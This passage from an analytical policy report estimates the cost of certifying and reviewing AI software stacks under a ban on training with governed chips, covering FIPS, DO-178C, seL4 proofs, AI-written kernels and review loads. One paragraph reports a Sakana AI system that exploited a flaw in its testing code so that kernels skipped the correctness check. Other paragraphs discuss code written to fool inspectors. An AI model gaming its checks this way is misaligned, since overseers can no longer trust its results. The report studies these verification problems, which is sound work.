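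By October 2026, Google had released TorchTPU as open source, and Meta was using it for language models, advertising and recommendations. Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026) gives Google's figures for training an 8-billion-weight model. The chips did useful arithmetic at up to 52 per cent of their theoretical peak, and training speed grew almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to 8,192. But support for a popular reinforcement-learning framework was still in preview, and the team behind one inference program hoped that by early 2027 it could support new open models on the day of their release.

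Huawei introduced CANN, the software for its Ascend chips, in 2018. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that customers found it unstable and that Huawei was sending engineers to help them move their code. In August 2025 the paper reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference. The account came from unnamed sources, but it suggests that a stack for inference alone is considerably easier to build than one for training, which would favour the certified packages.

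Companies seldom publish how many engineers such work takes. Judging by the dates, it seems to take about five to ten years to build a stack that developers will use willingly, and less for a second attempt by a company that already has good compilers. An authority might be quicker if chip makers cooperated, because it could start from their libraries and remove the operations it doesn't approve. But developers using ROCm or TorchTPU can fill a gap by writing their own kernel, whereas with an approved library they would have to report the gap and wait.

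### What certification has cost elsewhere

An authority also has to satisfy itself that the software does what it should. Three kinds of certification give some idea of the effort.

The US government requires its agencies to use encryption software validated under the FIPS 140 standard, now in its third version, FIPS 140-3. An independent laboratory tests the software, and government reviewers then check the laboratory's report. The OpenSSL project released version 3.0 of its widely used library in September 2021 and received a certificate for it under FIPS 140-2 in August 2022. Under FIPS 140-3, many companies have waited more than a year for the government review alone, and in 2024 the reviewers introduced a shortened "interim" validation to reduce the queue. Laboratory and consulting fees typically run from tens of thousands of dollars to a few hundred thousand.

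Certified encryption modules are small pieces of software that do standard calculations with known correct answers. An AI package is larger, and it is harder to test that it doesn't train models than to test that a module encrypts correctly. Under the encryption standard, when somebody finds a flaw in a certified module, an agency can keep running the flawed version or install the repaired one, which has no certificate yet. Operators of certified AI packages would often face the same choice.

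Aviation authorities are stricter. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, code whose failure could cause a crash must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them checked by someone independent of the developer. Tests must show that each condition in the code can change the outcome. Industry estimates of the cost of meeting the standard run up to about $100 a line, but they come largely from consultants and may be unreliable. At that rate, PyTorch's 900,000 lines of C++ would cost $90 million. However, the standard is designed to catch mistakes, not deliberate deception by the developer.

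A mathematical proof offers stronger protection. seL4 is a small kernel, the program at the core of an operating system (unrelated to the kernels that run on GPUs). In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C behave exactly as specified. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which roughly 9 went into tools and methods that others could reuse. They expected a similar project to take only 6 person-years. The total cost was under $400 a line, by the project's own estimates.

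| Code to be proved | Lines | Person-years at seL4's original rate | Person-years at the rate Klein and colleagues expected next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small inference program | 10,000 | 23 | 7 |
| PyTorch's C++ code | 900,000 | About 2,070 | About 620 |

These figures scale with the number of lines, which probably makes them too low for the larger program, because its parts interact in more ways. GPU code also runs thousands of threads at once, whereas the original proof covered a single processor core. The small program in the first row is plausible, since Andrej Karpathy's llama2.c, released in 2023, runs Llama models on an ordinary processor with about 700 lines of C. Commercial inference programs are far longer because they have to serve many customers quickly on many chips, so an authority that wanted a proof would have to persuade companies to accept a much simpler program.

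### What AI coding changes

All of those records come from people writing code by hand. AI systems have since become good at writing kernels. In early 2025, the best models wrote kernels that were both correct and faster than PyTorch's for fewer than 20 per cent of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a new benchmark. By December 2025, Meta researchers reported that their system TritorX had written kernels for Meta's own chip that passed more than 20,000 tests and covered 481 PyTorch operators, over twice the 200 in the example above.

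AI tools have also sped up work on whole programs. Sumner, a software developer, reported in July 2026 porting 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, nearly 49,000 lines a day. At that pace, 2.2 million lines, the size of PyTorch's Python and C++ code together, would take about 45 days. An approved library would largely be a port too, so it would share the advantages of one: the old code shows what the new code should do, and existing kernels provide correct results to test against. The years AMD and Google spent are therefore a poor guide to how long the writing would take now.

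In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that it said wrote GPU kernels with speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Users soon found that the system had exploited a flaw in the testing code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and the company acknowledged the error. Nobody had intended to deceive anyone in this case, but an adversary would deliberately look for similar gaps in the authority's tests.

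At 200 lines an hour, a normal pace for careful review, one person would need about 2,700 hours, or a year and a half of work, to review the 535,496 lines of code that took 11 days to write. A treaty might need reviewers from several governments to read all of it separately. That is feasible for a single library, but it becomes a problem if AI systems propose thousands of new kernels every week.

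Review at that pace also finds mainly honest mistakes. In 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a small compression program that many Linux systems use. A contributor had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, then hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The engineer found it only because logging in to his machine took about half a second longer than it should. Scher and Thiergart rate having inspectors review code at AI companies as medium feasibility within one to two years and not particularly difficult technically. That seems right for spotting an undisguised training run, but optimistic for detecting code written to fool the inspectors.

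Machine-checked proofs could relieve some of this pressure. If an AI system writes a kernel and a proof about it, a small, well-tested program can check each step of the proof. Reviewers then don't have to trust the AI and only have to read the statement that was proved. ProofWright, a system described in November 2025, proved memory and thread safety for about three-quarters of the AI-written kernels from the easiest level of KernelBench. It could prove that kernels computed the right function only for a simple class of kernels that handle each number separately, which excludes matrix multiplication.

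Even a complete proof that a kernel multiplies matrices correctly wouldn't help with a disallow list, because backpropagation needs correct matrix multiplication too. Proofs look more useful for a certified package. A proof might show that the program obeys the earlier rules on locked weights, cleared memory and text-only output, which is a property of one program, similar in kind to some that the seL4 researchers proved. Reviewers would still have to decide whether it is the right property to prove, and nobody appears to have proved anything so broad for a mixture of CPU and GPU code.

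So review probably becomes the bottleneck for both lists. The problem is worse for the approved library, because as kernels become faster to write, developers want to use more of them and in more combinations, while the authority's ability to judge them grows more slowly.

### Keeping a list up to date

After the first version is approved, each update also needs review. Suppose each of the 30 packages changes once a month and each review takes two person-weeks. That would require 360 reviews a year, or about 15 person-years at 48 working weeks a year. If the authority instead allows 100 models on 10 types of server, the same assumptions give 12,000 reviews and 500 person-years. Reviewers could save time by checking only what has changed, but small changes can have wide effects. When the seL4 team added support for interrupts and a new way of managing memory, re-checking the proof took 1.5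 to 2 person-years.

New chips would also require new reviews, because each generation of chip needs different machine code, which the authority would have to compile and certify. Reviewers might not need to read the same high-level program again, since OpenXLA promises that programs in StableHLO form will keep working for five years.

One effect of the delay is slower output for customers. Tom's Hardware reports that a tuned inference program for TPUs produced more than 700 tokens a second for one user of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. The program's standard published setup on the same number of Nvidia chips reached 452 tokens a second. The difference shows how much new software can affect speed, but it isn't a fair comparison of the chips, because the company that did the tuning supplied the figures and its version used an extra small model to speed up generation.

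Some improvements would not need a certificate. Help Net Security describes a program that sends each request to a server that has already processed some of the same text, so the server can reuse that work. One customer said this roughly quadrupled its daily output from the same chips. If certified servers accept and return only text, such a program could run outside them without approval, as long as it didn't need access to their internal state. An authority could reduce the cost of an allow list by including as little software as possible in each certified package.

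Improved kernels would need approval. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, rearranged the attention calculation to avoid moving intermediate results to and from memory. It trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as existing programs did. Business Standard notes that very few developers write all the code their chips run, so a ban on unapproved kernels would inconvenience few people directly. But FlashAttention came from a small group working outside the chip makers' libraries, and most of the industry later adopted it.

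### Researchers and scientific users

For many researchers, the harm would be much greater than a delay. Someone who studies new network designs changes the program several times a day, so a two-week review would effectively end the work. An approved library would be much better because it lets researchers combine operators freely, though they still couldn't write new kernels. A strict ban on training would stop most experimental AI research on the governed chips, along with a good deal of research on making models safer, whichever list enforced it.

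The same chips also run weather models, simulations of molecules and many other scientific programs. These often contain code that a few specialists have written over decades and still adjust. A ban on backpropagation would stop a few of these programs, such as the particle simulations, while an allow list would require the authority to review them all. Its reviewers would need to understand the science well enough to notice a training run hidden in the code.

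Scher and Thiergart discuss approving individual workloads in advance but warn that the verifier may need substantial access to the algorithms. A university might accept that, but a drug company might not. The simplest solution would be to exempt some chips and limit their bandwidth instead, as in the pods described earlier. However, an operator could ask for more exemptions than its scientific work required.

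### How much burden developers would tolerate

Petrie and Aarne give one of the few explicit guesses about how much extra cost AI developers would accept. They suggest 1 to 2 per cent in typical circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations require it and 20 per cent if there is high-level support. They call these figures a rough guess and made them for hardware added to each accelerator, so applying them to software is speculative.

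The cost of building the stack fits fairly easily within those limits. At seL4's $400 a line, proving 900,000 lines correct would cost $360 million. Repeating this for five types of chip would bring the total to $1.8 billion, which is 1.5 per cent of the $120 billion that Baker and colleagues estimate for replacing four million H100s. The calculation leaves out much of the stack, and there might not be enough people with the right skills to hire. Still, the one-off cost doesn't look like the main obstacle for governments that want a ban.

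Lost speed uses up the allowance much faster. If approved software runs 20 per cent slower, an operator needs 25 per cent more chips to do the same work, which is above the highest figure. To keep the increase within 5 per cent, the approved software could be at most about 4.8 per cent slower.

Delays in getting new software have a similar effect. Suppose, for illustration, that new software lets a chip do 30 per cent more work each year. An operator whose software is always a year out of date then needs 30 per cent more chips for the same work than one with the latest version.

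| Extra cost that developers would accept | Longest delay before approval |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent | About 4 weeks |
| 5 per cent | About 10 weeks |
| 20 per cent | About 8 months |

A review as slow as those for encryption software would exceed all three limits. Reviewers might finish reviewing a small change to a package they already know in four weeks, particularly with AI assistance, but probably not a new model on a new type of server.

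These percentages apply to a company that can still do its work at a higher price. A company or university that wants to train models on governed chips would lose the ability to do so, which makes its willingness to pay a few per cent more irrelevant. Its support for the rule would depend on whether it believed the ban was necessary and whether its competitors had to obey it too.
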